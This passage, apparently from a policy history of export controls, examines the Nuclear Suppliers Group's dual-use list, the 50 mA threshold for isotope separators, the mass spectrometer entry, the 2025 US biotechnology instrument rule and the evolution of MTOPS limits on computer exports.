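A national list is also limited because a refused buyer can try another country. The United States had been licensing these goods on a large scale for years. GAO (1983) counted about 10,000 nuclear-related dual-use items, worth about $1.5 billion, that the Commerce Department had licensed to 120 countries in a single year. Other suppliers had no agreed list of such goods, so an item that needed a licence in one country could be exported from another without one.

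The Nuclear Suppliers Group set up a working group in 1991 to fix this. Papers in a British Foreign Office file show some of the bargaining. NonPro Archive's *Pages 77-82 from FCO 177-102* (2023) describes a letter written between meetings in Brussels in June and in Annapolis. The writer proposed splitting the suppliers' guidelines into two parts, one for the existing rules and one for the dual-use rules. The new rules would apply to exports to all non-members, including states that already had nuclear weapons, and a secretariat would coordinate the work. NonPro Archive's *Pages 150-195 from FCO 177-102* (2023) summarises a meeting where delegates discussed how members would consult and notify one another, and how to check that they kept to the rules. The delegates hoped to finish by early 1992.

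The Brussels meeting took place in the same month as the truck chase at Fallujah, so suppliers had started on a dual-use list before they knew how far Iraq had got with separators. Iraq's purchases were reason enough to begin. The summer's discoveries probably explain why suppliers took a supposedly obsolete method so seriously in the final list.

Twenty-seven states adopted the arrangement in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) calls it "the most important export control initiative of recent years" and says that it filled "a significant gap", but does not mention Iraq. The two-part structure from the British file survived and remains today. Members accepted Japan's offer to act as a point of contact through its mission in Vienna instead of creating a secretariat. The guidelines call for licensing exports of listed items, with no exemption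 for nuclear-weapon states, but their firmest prohibition concerns use in states without nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, members agreed that significant new nuclear exports would require IAEA safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear activities.

The arrangement is based on letters rather than a treaty. Each government wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to follow the attached rules, and the agency circulated the text. In the letters, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (1992), the governments mention the need "to remove non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition". A common list serves that purpose well because no supplier can win an order by asking fewer questions if all have to ask the same ones about the same machine.

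The 1992 list covered much of what Iraq had been buying. Davis and Kay name presses, vacuum furnaces, machine tools and a precision measuring machine among the equipment Iraq had obtained "without setting off alarms or triggering export restraints". The list had entries for all four, each limited by size or performance. It also covered certain vacuum pumps and power supplies, which are used in separators and in much else. The 1992 guidelines did not yet have a catch-all control, but suppliers reserved the right to apply the rules to other significant items.

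### The 50 mA limit

Electromagnetic isotope separators were item 3.14 on the 1992 list. The entry covered machines "designed for or equipped with" one or more ion sources, the parts that produce the beam, whose "total ion beam current" can reach 50 milliamperes (mA) or more. The current measures how much electric charge the beam carries each second. Because each ion carries a charge, the current also indicates how many ions pass each second, which limits how much material the machine can collect.

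Beam current is an unusually good proxy because it limits how much enriched uranium a machine can produce, which is what governments worry about. The weight of the magnet or the price of the machine would be a poor guide. The drafters also chose their words so that the current would reflect the machine's full capacity. "Total" means that a machine with several small sources counts the same as a machine with one large one. "Designed for" covers a machine shipped without the source it was built to take.

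The IAEA circulated the entry with three notes. Under one, the entry applies whether the ion source and collectors are inside or outside the magnetic field. The drafters' reasoning is clearer in the other two.

The entry expressly includes separators for stable isotopes, such as those that supply hospitals and physics laboratories. The drafters explained that the isotopes of lead differ by one unit of mass and the two main isotopes of uranium by three, which makes uranium easier to separate. A machine that can handle lead is therefore "inherently capable of enriching the isotopes of uranium". This prevents an exporter from arguing, even in good faith, that a machine sold for medical isotopes has nothing to do with bombs. Actinide demonstrated the connection in August 2026, when it switched from a medical isotope to uranium.

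According to the remaining note, from 1992, one source at the 50 mA limit "will produce less than 3 g" of highly enriched uranium, the material for a bomb, in a year if it starts from natural uranium. Most notes on the list are instructions to exporters about how to measure a property or which products to leave out. Here the drafters explained their limit in terms of the outcome they feared, so anyone arguing for a different limit knows what they would be giving up.

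A bomb takes kilograms, so a limit of 3 grams a year looks very strict. The drafters did not explain in the published text why they chose so small an amount. The note can be read as a justification for leaving smaller machines uncontrolled, since a machine below the limit would make even less and pose little danger. On this reading, the drafters had measured what the limit would miss and accepted it.

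A low limit also makes sense because a state can learn from small machines how to build large ones. The Iraqi programme moved from small experimental machines to large ones, and its engineers solved their main problems on the prototypes. A state that buys a research separator gets a working example to study, which may be useful even if it produces almost nothing. Under the guidelines, a supplier should obtain an assurance covering the item "or any replica thereof" before approving a sale.

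The entry therefore covers research machines, and a producer of medical isotopes with no interest in uranium may need a licence to buy one. This over-inclusion is mild because there are few buyers, they can still be granted a licence, and the paperwork is minor compared with the price of a separator. Where the civil market was larger, drafters made exceptions. A neighbouring entry covers certain powerful superconducting magnets but exempts those made for medical scanners, because hospitals buy so many.

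The weakness of the separator entry is that it applies to one machine at a time, and its note describes the output of one source, so it takes no account of how many machines a buyer has. It would not have stopped Iraq either, because Iraq built all its separators itself, from the first experimental machines, which were well below the limit, to the production machines, which were designed to run far above it. The entry prevents a state from buying a finished separator without scrutiny. To interfere with a programme like Iraq's, governments have to rely on the entries for general industrial equipment, where civil buyers far outnumber suspicious ones and the thresholds are much less closely tied to the danger.

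### The same number with a purpose test

A second US rule on separators uses the same figure. It comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses exports of equipment made for nuclear use. *Appendix H to Part 110*, which dates from 1996 and was amended in 2014, describes what the rule covers: separators "especially designed or prepared for the separation of uranium isotopes" and their components, including ion sources that can supply a total beam of 50 mA or more.

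In the dual-use entry, the 50 mA figure determines whether a whole machine is on the list. The NRC rule instead covers whole machines according to their purpose, and as the appendix is worded, a separator built for uranium has no minimum current. The 50 mA figure there applies to ion sources as separate parts. A final paragraph also covers any other component especially designed or prepared for an electromagnetic enrichment plant, with no numerical threshold.

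Each version suits a different kind of machine. If a separator is built for uranium, an official can see the risk without measuring anything. For a general-purpose separator, the stated purpose is little help, because the same machine can process uranium or do other work, and the buyer can change its use after delivery. The control then has to rely on the threshold alone, which an exporter can't avoid by describing the product differently.

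Under section 110.8 of its rules, the NRC licenses plants and specially made equipment for separating uranium isotopes, "other than analytical instruments", and leaves other nuclear-related goods to the Commerce Department. Two separators with identical ion sources can therefore fall under different agencies if their makers intended them for different customers. Because of the exception for analytical instruments, a laboratory device that sorts uranium ions to measure them is not an enrichment machine under these rules, although it works on the same principle as one.

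### Parts, upgrades and software keys

A limit on a finished machine does little if sellers can ship the machine inside something else or if its performance can change after delivery. The list has several rules for these cases, some general and some attached to single entries.

Under general note 3, an uncontrolled product that contains a controlled part needs the same scrutiny as the part if the part is its "principal element" and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Governments should consider quantity, value and technical know-how in deciding what counts as principal. A licensing officer can therefore treat a harmless-looking installation as a controlled item because of what is in it. General note 4, on shipping an item as component parts, is vaguer. In it, governments promise to keep looking for a workable definition of component parts, a promise that was already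 in the IAEA's 1992 circular and is still in the 2023 edition. Under a further note, second-hand machines count the same as new ones.

These notes give governments room to judge, but two officials who read a number the same way may well disagree about which part of a factory line is its principal element.

Upgrades are a harder problem. The 1992 drafters dealt with them in the entry for the electronic units that control machine tools, where the limit was based on how many movements a unit could coordinate at once. The entry also covered some units below the limit if extra circuit boards could take them over it, even when the boards were not in the shipment.

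This approach worked for boards, but control was moving into software. By the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998), the list controlled software that makes an electronic device act as such a unit, whether exported separately or already installed. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2000) includes "software" in the title of the guidelines for the first time.

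The 2023 edition goes further for frequency changers and high-speed cameras. Frequency changers alter the frequency of a power supply to set the speed of motors, and both ordinary factories and centrifuge plants use them. High-speed cameras have many scientific uses and also help in testing nuclear explosive designs. For both, the Nuclear Suppliers Group now controls software and encryption keys "specially designed to enhance or release the performance characteristics" of the equipment. Software or a key needs a licence if its maker designed it to raise an uncontrolled device's performance above the limit. Software designed to improve an already controlled device also needs a licence, as does a key designed to improve an already controlled camera. The 1998 entry for frequency changers had no such controls.

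Such rules are necessary because a maker can build one model and use software to limit the performance of a cheaper version. The figure on the data sheet then depends on the software as well as the hardware. A note to the frequency changer entry therefore leaves the government to decide whether a particular device meets the limits, "taking into account hardware and software constraints". Sellers may still send corrections for faults in equipment they exported legally, provided that the update does not improve the equipment's performance in other ways.

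Separators have no equivalent software entry, but one is less necessary because the separator entry already covers a machine designed for a source above the limit.

### A limit that has not moved

The separator entry has barely changed since 1992. The IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States* (1996) and the 1998 text give the same limit, and a later renumbering turned item 3.14 into 3.B.5. The one noticeable edit is to the note on output, which originally stated that a 50 mA source will produce less than 3 grams a year. The 2023 edition states that it "cannot produce more than 3 g", which reads more like a physical limit than a forecast, though the practical meaning is almost the same.

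Other entries on the list have had less stable histories:

| Item | Limit in 1992 | Limit in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic isotope separators | Total ion beam current of 50 mA | Same |
| Framing cameras, which take very rapid series of pictures | More than 225,000 frames per second, for mechanical cameras | Same figure, but for all framing cameras |
| Laboratory guns that fire high-speed projectiles | 2 km per second | 1.5 km per second |
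| Oscilloscopes, which display rapid electrical signals | Bandwidth of 1 GHz for most analogue models | None; members deleted the entry in 1997 |

The members tightened the limit for guns and widened the camera entry without changing its numerical limit. They removed oscilloscopes from the list. Fast oscilloscopes can record the very brief signals from a nuclear test, and an Iraqi military organisation had bought some from the United States in 1988, according to the Wisconsin Project. In the letters that announced the deletion, governments cited only "developments in nuclear-related technology". A likely explanation is that electronics had improved until ordinary instruments exceeded the limit, so the entry covered a growing number of laboratories and officials could infer less about a buyer from it.

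Separators have so far avoided that problem. The relation between beam current and output is set by physics, so it does not change with each generation of products, and no mass market has pushed ordinary machines past 50 mA. The second condition is less likely to last. If companies such as Actinide begin to sell separators as well as isotopes, licensing officers will see many more applications from buyers with a good civilian reason to want a machine well over the limit.

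## Laboratory mass spectrometers on the control list

A mass spectrometer sorts ions by the same physics as a separator that enriches uranium, but it handles so little material that it can only be used to measure what a sample contains. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still lists certain mass spectrometers directly after separators, as item 3.B.6, in the chapter of its dual-use list on separating uranium isotopes. This is probably because anyone who enriches uranium has to check the product. Uranium with 4% uranium-235 looks and reacts almost exactly like uranium with 90%, so operators need measurements to know whether their plant works.

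Hospitals, mining companies and water suppliers also use mass spectrometers to analyze samples, and together they buy far more of them than enrichment plants do. The drafters had to describe the spectrometers that matter for uranium without covering all the others, and they could not do that with performance figures alone.

### Two numbers and five types

Item 3.B.6 covers a mass spectrometer only if it belongs to one of five types and meets two numerical limits. It must be able to measure ions of 230 atomic mass units or more, a unit being about the mass of a hydrogen atom. Its resolution must also be better than 2 parts in 230, which means that near that mass it can distinguish two ions that differ by less than two units.

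Both figures make sense for uranium, whose two main isotopes have masses of about 235 and 238. The first limit is just below those masses, and an instrument that can't reach 230 is of little use for measuring uranium atoms. The isotopes are three units apart, so any spectrometer that meets the second limit can distinguish them with some margin.

The limits therefore describe roughly the minimum an instrument needs for the job, whereas many other thresholds on the list pick out high performers, such as the most accurate machine tools. Spectrometers that test for drugs and pesticides easily meet both limits, because many of those molecules weigh several hundred units and the instruments routinely distinguish ions one unit apart. If the entry specified only these two numbers, it would cover a large share of the mass spectrometers in hospitals, drug companies and food-testing laboratories.

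The list of types keeps most of those out. The types differ mainly in how the instrument turns a sample into ions:

| Listed type | How it makes ions | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Inductively coupled plasma (ICP/MS) | A very hot gas breaks the sample into charged atoms | Metals in drinking water, food and blood |
| Glow discharge | An electrical discharge knocks atoms off a solid | Impurities in high-purity metals |
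| Thermal ionisation | A hot metal filament gives off ions of the sample | Dating rocks |
| Electron bombardment, with a particular inlet and cold trap | A beam of electrons strikes a gas | Isotopes in samples of uranium hexafluoride |
| Any type with a microfluorination source designed for actinides | The source treats the sample with fluorine | Uranium, plutonium and similar heavy elements |

The plasma, glow discharge and thermal types are general laboratory instruments. ICP/MS is the most common of them, and manufacturers build it to measure nearly every element up to uranium. Practically every model meets both limits, so they exclude almost none, and an exporter can classify an ICP/MS almost entirely by its type. The other two descriptions are more closely tied to an instrument's purpose. According to a technical note, the electron bombardment spectrometers described in the entry typically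 analyse samples of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that most enrichment plants process.

Rock dating shows how closely the civil and nuclear uses overlap. A geologist can date a crystal by measuring its uranium and lead isotopes, and an enrichment plant checks its product by measuring uranium isotopes. Because both need the same capability, no property of the instrument could separate one customer from the other.

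Neither number measures accuracy. In 1948 American officials had used the accuracy with which a method measured the share of each isotope to limit what scientists could publish about isotope analysis. Resolution only determines whether two isotopes show up separately, while accuracy determines how well the operator knows their ratio, which is closer to what an enrichment programme needs. Because item 3.B.6 leaves accuracy out, it treats a routine instrument for testing tap water the same as a specialist one that measures isotope ratios to many decimal places. But accuracy would be hard to write into a rule, since it depends on the operator and the reference materials as well as the machine.

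Item 3.B.6 also does not specify how to measure resolution, although the group's guidelines explain at length how to test a machine tool, down to the room temperature. Their definition of "resolution", the smallest step that a measuring device can show, suits a length gauge but not a spectrometer. Chemists have more than one convention for stating resolution, and these can give different figures for the same instrument. This probably causes few disputes, because instrument type determines most of what the entry covers, and most instruments of the listed types are far past the limit under any convention.

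The entry also covers ion sources for the listed spectrometers, so these are controlled even as spare parts. Stricter rules apply to spectrometers especially designed to analyse samples on line in an enrichment plant, straight from the stream of uranium hexafluoride. These instruments are on the Trigger List, and in the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rather than the Commerce Department, licenses their export.

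### Same numbers, new descriptions

The numerical thresholds have been stable since at least February 1998. The list the IAEA circulated that month covered spectrometers under item 3.7, with the same threshold of 230 atomic mass units and the same resolution of 2 parts in 230. It described the plasma, glow discharge and thermal types in the same words as the current list. But it had six types instead of five, and it described the instruments for analysing gas quite differently.

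In 1998 those descriptions depended largely on what the instrument was made of. Uranium hexafluoride is corrosive, so the entry covered electron bombardment spectrometers whose source chamber was made of or lined with materials that resist it. A separate paragraph covered molecular beam spectrometers, which shoot a narrow beam of the sample into the source. These were controlled if they had either a resistant chamber or a stainless steel or molybdenum chamber with a cold trap that could reach −80 °C.

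The current text merges the two paragraphs and drops the references to materials. It describes an instrument by how the sample enters and by whether a cold trap catches the part of the sample that the electrons do not ionize. The −80 °C figure is unchanged. New notes give other names for the instrument and exclude one cooling device from the definition of a cold trap.

A likely reason for the rewrite is that materials had been a poor guide. Many kinds of laboratory equipment contain stainless steel, and what counts as "resistant" is a matter of judgement. An official can check an inlet and a trap against a drawing, and those features are also a better indication of what the instrument is for. The notes probably help exporters most, since a manufacturer that sells "electron ionisation" spectrometers might not recognise its product as "electron bombardment".

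The new wording came out of a general review. The suppliers began re-examining every entry on both of their lists in 2009, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*. In June 2013 they agreed on 53 changes to reflect technology that had "increased, decreased or changed the nature of the proliferation threat". The IAEA published the revised lists that November.

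The commission, which regulates nuclear exports from Canada, had taken part in the review. Its proposal sets Canada's existing wording beside the new text and marks each change as substantive or not. For spectrometers, it marked the opening line, which contains both numbers, as unchanged in substance and the list of types as changed. Members treated other entries differently:

| Item | Before the review | After the review |
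|---|---|---|
| Copper vapour lasers | Average power of 40 W | 30 W |
| Frequency changers | 600 to 2,000 Hz, controlled to better than 0.1% | 600 Hz or more, controlled to better than 0.2% |
| Filament winding machines, which wind fibre into tubes | Tubes at least 600 mm long | At least 300 mm long |
| Certain converters for making ammonia | Listed | Deleted |
| Chambers for containing test explosions | Not listed | Listed |

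All three numerical changes in the table brought more machines under control. Civil products had improved in the meantime, which on its own would have been a reason to loosen the limits, so members must have grown more worried about what buyers could do with modest equipment. In the spectrometer entry, however, they could usefully change only the types, because raising the mass limit above uranium would defeat the entry's purpose and lowering it would add instruments that can't measure uranium.

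One of Canada's corrections restored a missing minus sign. Its regulations covered large vacuum pumps that could reach a pressure better than 10⁴ torr, instead of the 10⁻⁴ torr in the agreed list. Ordinary air pressure is about 760 torr, so every pump met that condition, and only the limits on size and pumping speed had any effect. Numerical limits are easy to miscopy, and a reader without technical training may not notice the error.

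### Why oscilloscopes left the list

In letters dated 30 September 1997, the nuclear suppliers kept the spectrometer entry but dropped the one for oscilloscopes. The deleted entry also covered transient recorders, which capture a single brief electrical signal. Ordinary electronics had probably reached the entry's bandwidth limit of 1 GHz by then.

Uranium's unchanging mass and the increasing speed of electronics only partly explain the different outcomes. The signals from a nuclear test are no faster than they used to be, so the 1 GHz limit was tied to a fixed need, just as the 230-unit limit is. Ordinary spectrometers also exceed their limit at least as easily as ordinary oscilloscopes exceeded theirs. But the spectrometer entry also lists types of instrument, and this list still separates some spectrometers from the rest now that the numbers no longer do. A drafter may not be able to make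 a similar list for oscilloscopes, because one used in a weapons test may have no useful design difference from one used in a television factory.

The United States still controls fast oscilloscopes, but for general national security reasons. In August 2026, entry 3A002 in the eCFR had a bandwidth limit of 60 GHz per channel, sixty times the old nuclear figure, and a limit on electrical noise. The entry covers equipment for the most advanced electronics, but not the level of performance that worried the nuclear suppliers in 1992. Officials can keep a threshold selective by raising it as products improve, but they may then be controlling a different capability from the one they started with.

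### What a listing means for a laboratory

Under this entry, companies that make or sell ICP/MS instruments must apply for a licence to fill some ordinary foreign orders. The American version, entry 3A233, has the same numerical thresholds and covers the same five types. The Commerce Department controls these instruments for nuclear non-proliferation and anti-terrorism reasons, and its country chart shows which destinations an exporter needs a licence for.

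Many entries on the US list include exceptions that let a seller ship without a licence, for example when the shipment is below a certain value or goes to one of a broad group of less sensitive countries. Entry 3A233 has neither of these. A firm can send certain customers a controlled oscilloscope worth up to $3,000 without a licence, but there is no such exception for a replacement ion source for a controlled spectrometer, however cheap. Some exceptions elsewhere in the regulations do not depend on the entry, so items under 3A233 do not always need a licence.

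The controls also affect what university staff can share with others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls the technology to develop, produce or use a listed spectrometer, which can include manuals, training and advice. This would be unworkable for teaching and research without the exemptions for information in the public domain and for "basic scientific research". The guidelines define such research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. A chemist can therefore publish a method or teach from a textbook. The exemptions cover only knowledge, so a department may still need a licence to lend or donate its old ICP/MS to a partner abroad.

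Once a supplier government approves the sale of an instrument, the approval also covers the minimum technology that the same customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it, so the manual does not need a separate licence.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission proposed that exporters should have written compliance procedures, including staff training and internal audits, and submit them with their first application. They would also have to name any countries the goods were likely to pass through and keep records for six years instead of one. The commission expected little overall change in the burden on companies, but this expectation was not based on measurements, since it also asked them how many hours the new tasks would take and what those hours would cost. A large instrument maker can spread such costs over many sales, unlike a small firm or a university that ships one spectrometer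 every few years.

The proposal would have exempted several products with little weapons value, such as tritium in watches and thorium in welding rods. Regulators can exempt a welding rod based on what it is, but exempting a water laboratory's spectrometer would be much harder because an identical instrument could be used in an enrichment programme.

### Complaints from China

In an analysis reported by Chemistry World in 2021, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences concluded that more than 40% of the items on the US control list are scientific instruments that Chinese laboratories need. Many entries do not use an instrument's ordinary name, so the researchers used language-processing software to identify them. They then grouped the most frequently controlled instruments by field to find out where the restrictions did the most damage. Analytical instruments such as mass spectrometers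 were among the most tightly controlled, along with process equipment and instruments for testing performance.

The 40% figure is better evidence of how much scientific equipment the rules mention than of how many experiments they prevented. It comes from an analysis of the list's text, and a listed instrument may still reach its buyer, with or without a licence. The researchers also defined laboratory instruments broadly. Their count of more than 2,000 items of process laboratory equipment seems to include the lithography machines that chip factories use.

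Other signs suggest that the restrictions had some effect. Chinese press reports described growing difficulty in buying American research equipment after 2018, when the Trump administration stepped up export controls. Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that China had called scientific measurement "an Achilles heel". She thought the attention Chinese researchers paid to the controls implied some impact, but this inference is fairly weak, because researchers who want public money for Chinese-made instruments have a reason to emphasise the problem. Her stronger point is that precision instruments take long experience to design and use well, so a country can't quickly replace the ones it has been importing.

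China was importing almost $100 billion worth of laboratory equipment a year at the time. This market is far larger than the one for isotope separators, so a strict rule costs more and gives a foreign government more reason to fund domestic suppliers. China's 2021 five-year plan aimed to reduce dependence on imported technology. If the plan succeeds, American companies will lose sales, and American officials will lose the information about buyers that they get from licence applications.

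The paper noted that medical diagnostic equipment was free of export controls, but correctly warned that instruments for biochemical testing might become a new target after the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The 2025 rule on biotechnology instruments

In January 2025 the United States placed a new control on certain spectrometers for reasons unrelated to uranium. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (Federal Register, 2025) created entry 3A069 for two kinds of instrument.

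Entry 3A069 covers two kinds of laboratory instrument. The first is the flow cytometer, which measures several characteristics of individual cells, along with related machines that sort cells. The entry covers these if they have 26 or more detectors or channels, or if they are specially designed for spectral analysis. The second is the mass spectrometer combined with liquid chromatography, which separates a dissolved mixture before the spectrometer analyses it. These are standard instruments in drug and food laboratories, and the nuclear entry does not list them as a type. Entry 3A069 covers only those "specially designed" for top-down proteomics, which studies an organism's proteins by measuring them whole instead of first cutting them into pieces.

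The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about the data the instruments could generate. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), BIS described them as "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets" and acknowledged their wide range of civil uses. In the rule itself, BIS wrote that countries of concern could misuse the data to train AI systems for military purposes, and named human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials inspired by biology and "possibly biological weapons". The agency was already restricting chips for training AI, and the new entry applied the same approach to another input, the data.

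Many more steps lie between the controlled property and the feared outcome for these instruments than for separators. A 50 mA ion source can produce up to a known amount of enriched uranium. A cytometer with 26 channels produces measurements, and someone then has to combine them into a dataset, train a model on it and turn the model into something of military value. The result of each step also depends on other factors, such as the samples, the scientists' skill and the computing power. Laboratories publish a great deal of biological data, so a country can train models on measurements it did not make. The control is more effective where the useful data are unpublished or come from a particular population, because a government would then have to make the measurements itself.

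The number of channels is a reasonable guide to how much an instrument records about each cell, but not to how many cells a country's laboratories measure in a year. Both the detail and the quantity of data matter for training an AI model. BIS did not explain in the rule why it chose 26, so critics have no underlying estimate to dispute, such as the yearly output behind the separator limit.

For spectrometers, BIS based the control on the purpose the instrument was designed for instead of a numerical threshold. A limit on mass range or resolution, as in the nuclear entry, would have covered many instruments used for routine work. The purpose test avoids this but is harder for exporters to apply. Much of the equipment for studying whole proteins can also study fragments, so exporters have to determine what the designers intended.

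Before the rule, both kinds of instrument came under a much lighter entry, as WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025), a law firm's note on the change, points out. That entry, 3A999, is still the default for any mass spectrometer not described elsewhere. The US list therefore had three levels of control for mass spectrometers after January 2025:

| Entry | Mass spectrometers covered | Where exports need a licence |
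|---|---|---|
| 3A233 | Five types that meet both numerical limits | Destinations that the country chart marks for nuclear non-proliferation or anti-terrorism reasons |
| 3A069 | Liquid chromatography models specially designed for top-down proteomics | Countries outside a mostly allied group, though an exception frees many of them |
| 3A999 | All others | Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea |

License applications for 3A069 instruments face a presumption of denial if the destination is China or another country on two of the US government's lists of concern, Macau, or an embargoed state. Officials review other applications case by case, considering whether the instrument would contribute significantly to a country's military potential. Exporters must also file electronic records of every shipment to a wider group of countries, which lets the government track the trade.

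In the Federal Register, BIS estimated that the rule would add about 1,170 licences a year and 580 hours of paperwork, or roughly half an hour for each application. This badly understates the burden on a seller whose main customers are in China, because its applications will probably be refused. The entry excludes instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised as medical devices, or that are exempt from its premarket notification, provided that they are on the agency's official list of devices. Research instruments therefore lost the freedom that the Chinese researchers had noted in 2021, but medical diagnostic equipment largely kept it.

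BIS accepted comments on the rule until 17 March 2025. According to the eCFR, the entry was still in force in August 2026, with the same 26 channels and test of purpose.

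## Computer speed limits since the 1990s

The export limit on isotope separators has stayed at 50 mA since 1992. The United States adopted a single speed limit for computers at about the same time and had raised it almost a thousandfold by 2002. Ordinary computers get faster every year, so officials repeatedly had to decide which machines they could still usefully control.

### From named machines to a number

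In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American exporters needed approval to send almost any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study, describes how the personal computer ended that policy. Factories around the world were making millions of small machines, and nobody could keep track of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the approval requirement for the first of these machines, including IBM's PC-XT.

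The largest machines remained under export control. In 1984 the United States reached an agreement with Japan, whose supercomputer makers had begun to compete with American ones. The two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers and coordinated their export. Buyers could face security conditions such as round-the-clock surveillance or audits of what the machine had run. The governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to think that licensing decisions were arbitrary.

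In 1991 the two governments stopped naming machines and defined a supercomputer as any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. According to an appendix in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), progress in computing had already made fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. Workstation makers soon became subject to supercomputer rules. When President Clinton visited one of them, Silicon Graphics, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's machines now exceeded it. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS a year later, though the United States had wanted 2,000.

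### How MTOPS worked

In 1990, CoCom adopted composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in MTOPS, to rate every kind of computer on one scale. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), sets out the calculation in three steps.

The exporter first calculates how many operations each computing element, usually an arithmetic unit, can complete per second. For floating-point arithmetic, which most scientific programs use, this is the rate for addition or multiplication, whichever is faster.

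The exporter then multiplies the rate by a factor based on the length of the numbers, 1/3 + (length in bits)/96. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, so less precise arithmetic counts for less.

The last step combines the elements, counting the fastest in full and the others only in part, because processors that share a job lose time exchanging data. Where each element has its own memory and a fast enough connection, elements 2 to 32 count at 75%, elements 33 to 64 at 60%, elements 65 to 256 at 45%, and any beyond that at 30%. A machine with 64 elements of 100 MTOPS each would score 100 + (31 × 75) + (32 × 60), or 4,345 MTOPS, about two-thirds of the simple total.

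A note in the 1994 rule excluded computers joined by a local network from this step. Sixty-four 100-MTOPS workstations on such a network counted as 64 separate machines, even if they worked on the same problem.

CTP was calculated from a machine's specifications, so nobody had to run a test. CoCom's members had wanted a measure that did not depend on software. The resulting measure was easy to apply but left out much of what determines whether a computer can do a particular job. Goodman and colleagues list memory, the speed of data exchange with other devices, physical size and ruggedness among the omissions. They cite a NASA study in which slightly over half of a set of test programs were too big to run on any of the agency's workstations, a limitation that the workstations' CTP did not reflect.

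### A floor and a ceiling for the limit

*Building on the Basics* was written for the Commerce and Defense departments, which wanted to know whether a defensible limit still existed. Its framework starts from three conditions. An important security problem must require high-performance computing. A country of concern must have the scientists and the military to use the results. And governments must be able to control the machines that can do the work.

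These conditions produce a range for the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get anyway, either by building it or because suppliers cannot keep track of where it goes. A limit below that speed burdens sellers without keeping much computing power from anyone. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding important application that requires more than the lower bound. If the limit is above that speed, foreign buyers can get a computer for the application without a licence. If no important application needs more than the lower bound, no useful limit exists.

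Goodman and colleagues looked at size, price, numbers sold, sales through dealers, and ease of upgrading to decide which computers were uncontrollable. A maker can keep track of a dozen machines, but companies told the researchers that tracking became difficult at some point between about 200 and several thousand. Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor computer for $128,000, and its owner could add boards to turn it into the 18-processor version, which sold for $1.2 million. Several thousand machines in that family were already in use. The researchers assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once a second-hand market had developed, but allowed that one year might be more realistic for some models.

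India had bought an American Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau, but the security conditions kept the country's other scientists from using it. Partly out of frustration with such conditions, Indian engineers built their own machine, the Param, from Western processors on open sale. They had installed more than 30 Params by the mid-1990s, some in Canada and Europe. The controls thus encouraged an Indian computer industry, but by 1995 Western computers whose export could not be controlled were faster than anything India, China or Russia had built.

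Goodman and colleagues asked engineers what the smallest adequate computer for each application would have been. Engineers were not used to this question, since they normally want a bigger computer, and some of their answers were very low. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computational scientists estimated that a machine of 0.8 MTOPS would have just met their needs. An official who based a limit on the computers American programmes used could therefore have set it more than 200 times too high.

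The study also undercut the traditional reasons for supercomputer controls. In 1991 the White House had cited mainly nuclear weapons and missiles to justify them. But engineers had designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators, and for more advanced ones, test data mattered more than computing power. Codebreaking by trying every key didn't require a supercomputer either, because the work could be divided among many small machines. The stronger reasons for controls in 1995 were conventional weapons design and military operations, especially where a computer had to process large amounts of sensor data in real time or fit inside an aircraft.

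### The range in mid-1995

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS for mid-1995 and expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. They also found a cluster of applications that needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, including developing acoustic sensors and processing some radar images. Another group, which included military weather forecasting and unmanned aircraft, needed 10,000 to 15,000 MTOPS.

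Very few applications fell between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 7,000 would protect almost as much as a limit of 4,200. A limit of 4,200 to 5,000 would quickly become obsolete in 1996, while one of 7,000 should last until the end of that year. Industry would gain little at first, because makers had sold only several tens of machines at around that level, but within one to three years such machines would cost less than a million dollars and attract many more buyers. A limit above 7,000 would leave the sensor and radar work unprotected for little benefit.

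By the same forecasts, the answer would not hold for long. Once the lower bound reached 7,600 MTOPS, much of the first cluster would be out of reach of any control. Goodman and colleagues expected the bound to pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade, which is above the second cluster as well. New applications would appear, and they thought some would always need the fastest machines available. But a limit could not keep protecting the applications that had justified it in 1995, and they recommended a review at least every year.

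### Different limits for different buyers

The government followed the study fairly closely. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), officials determined that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years, and that those at or above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic applications. They wanted the policy to stay effective for 18 to 24 months, so they set the main limit close to the level they expected the lower bound to reach.

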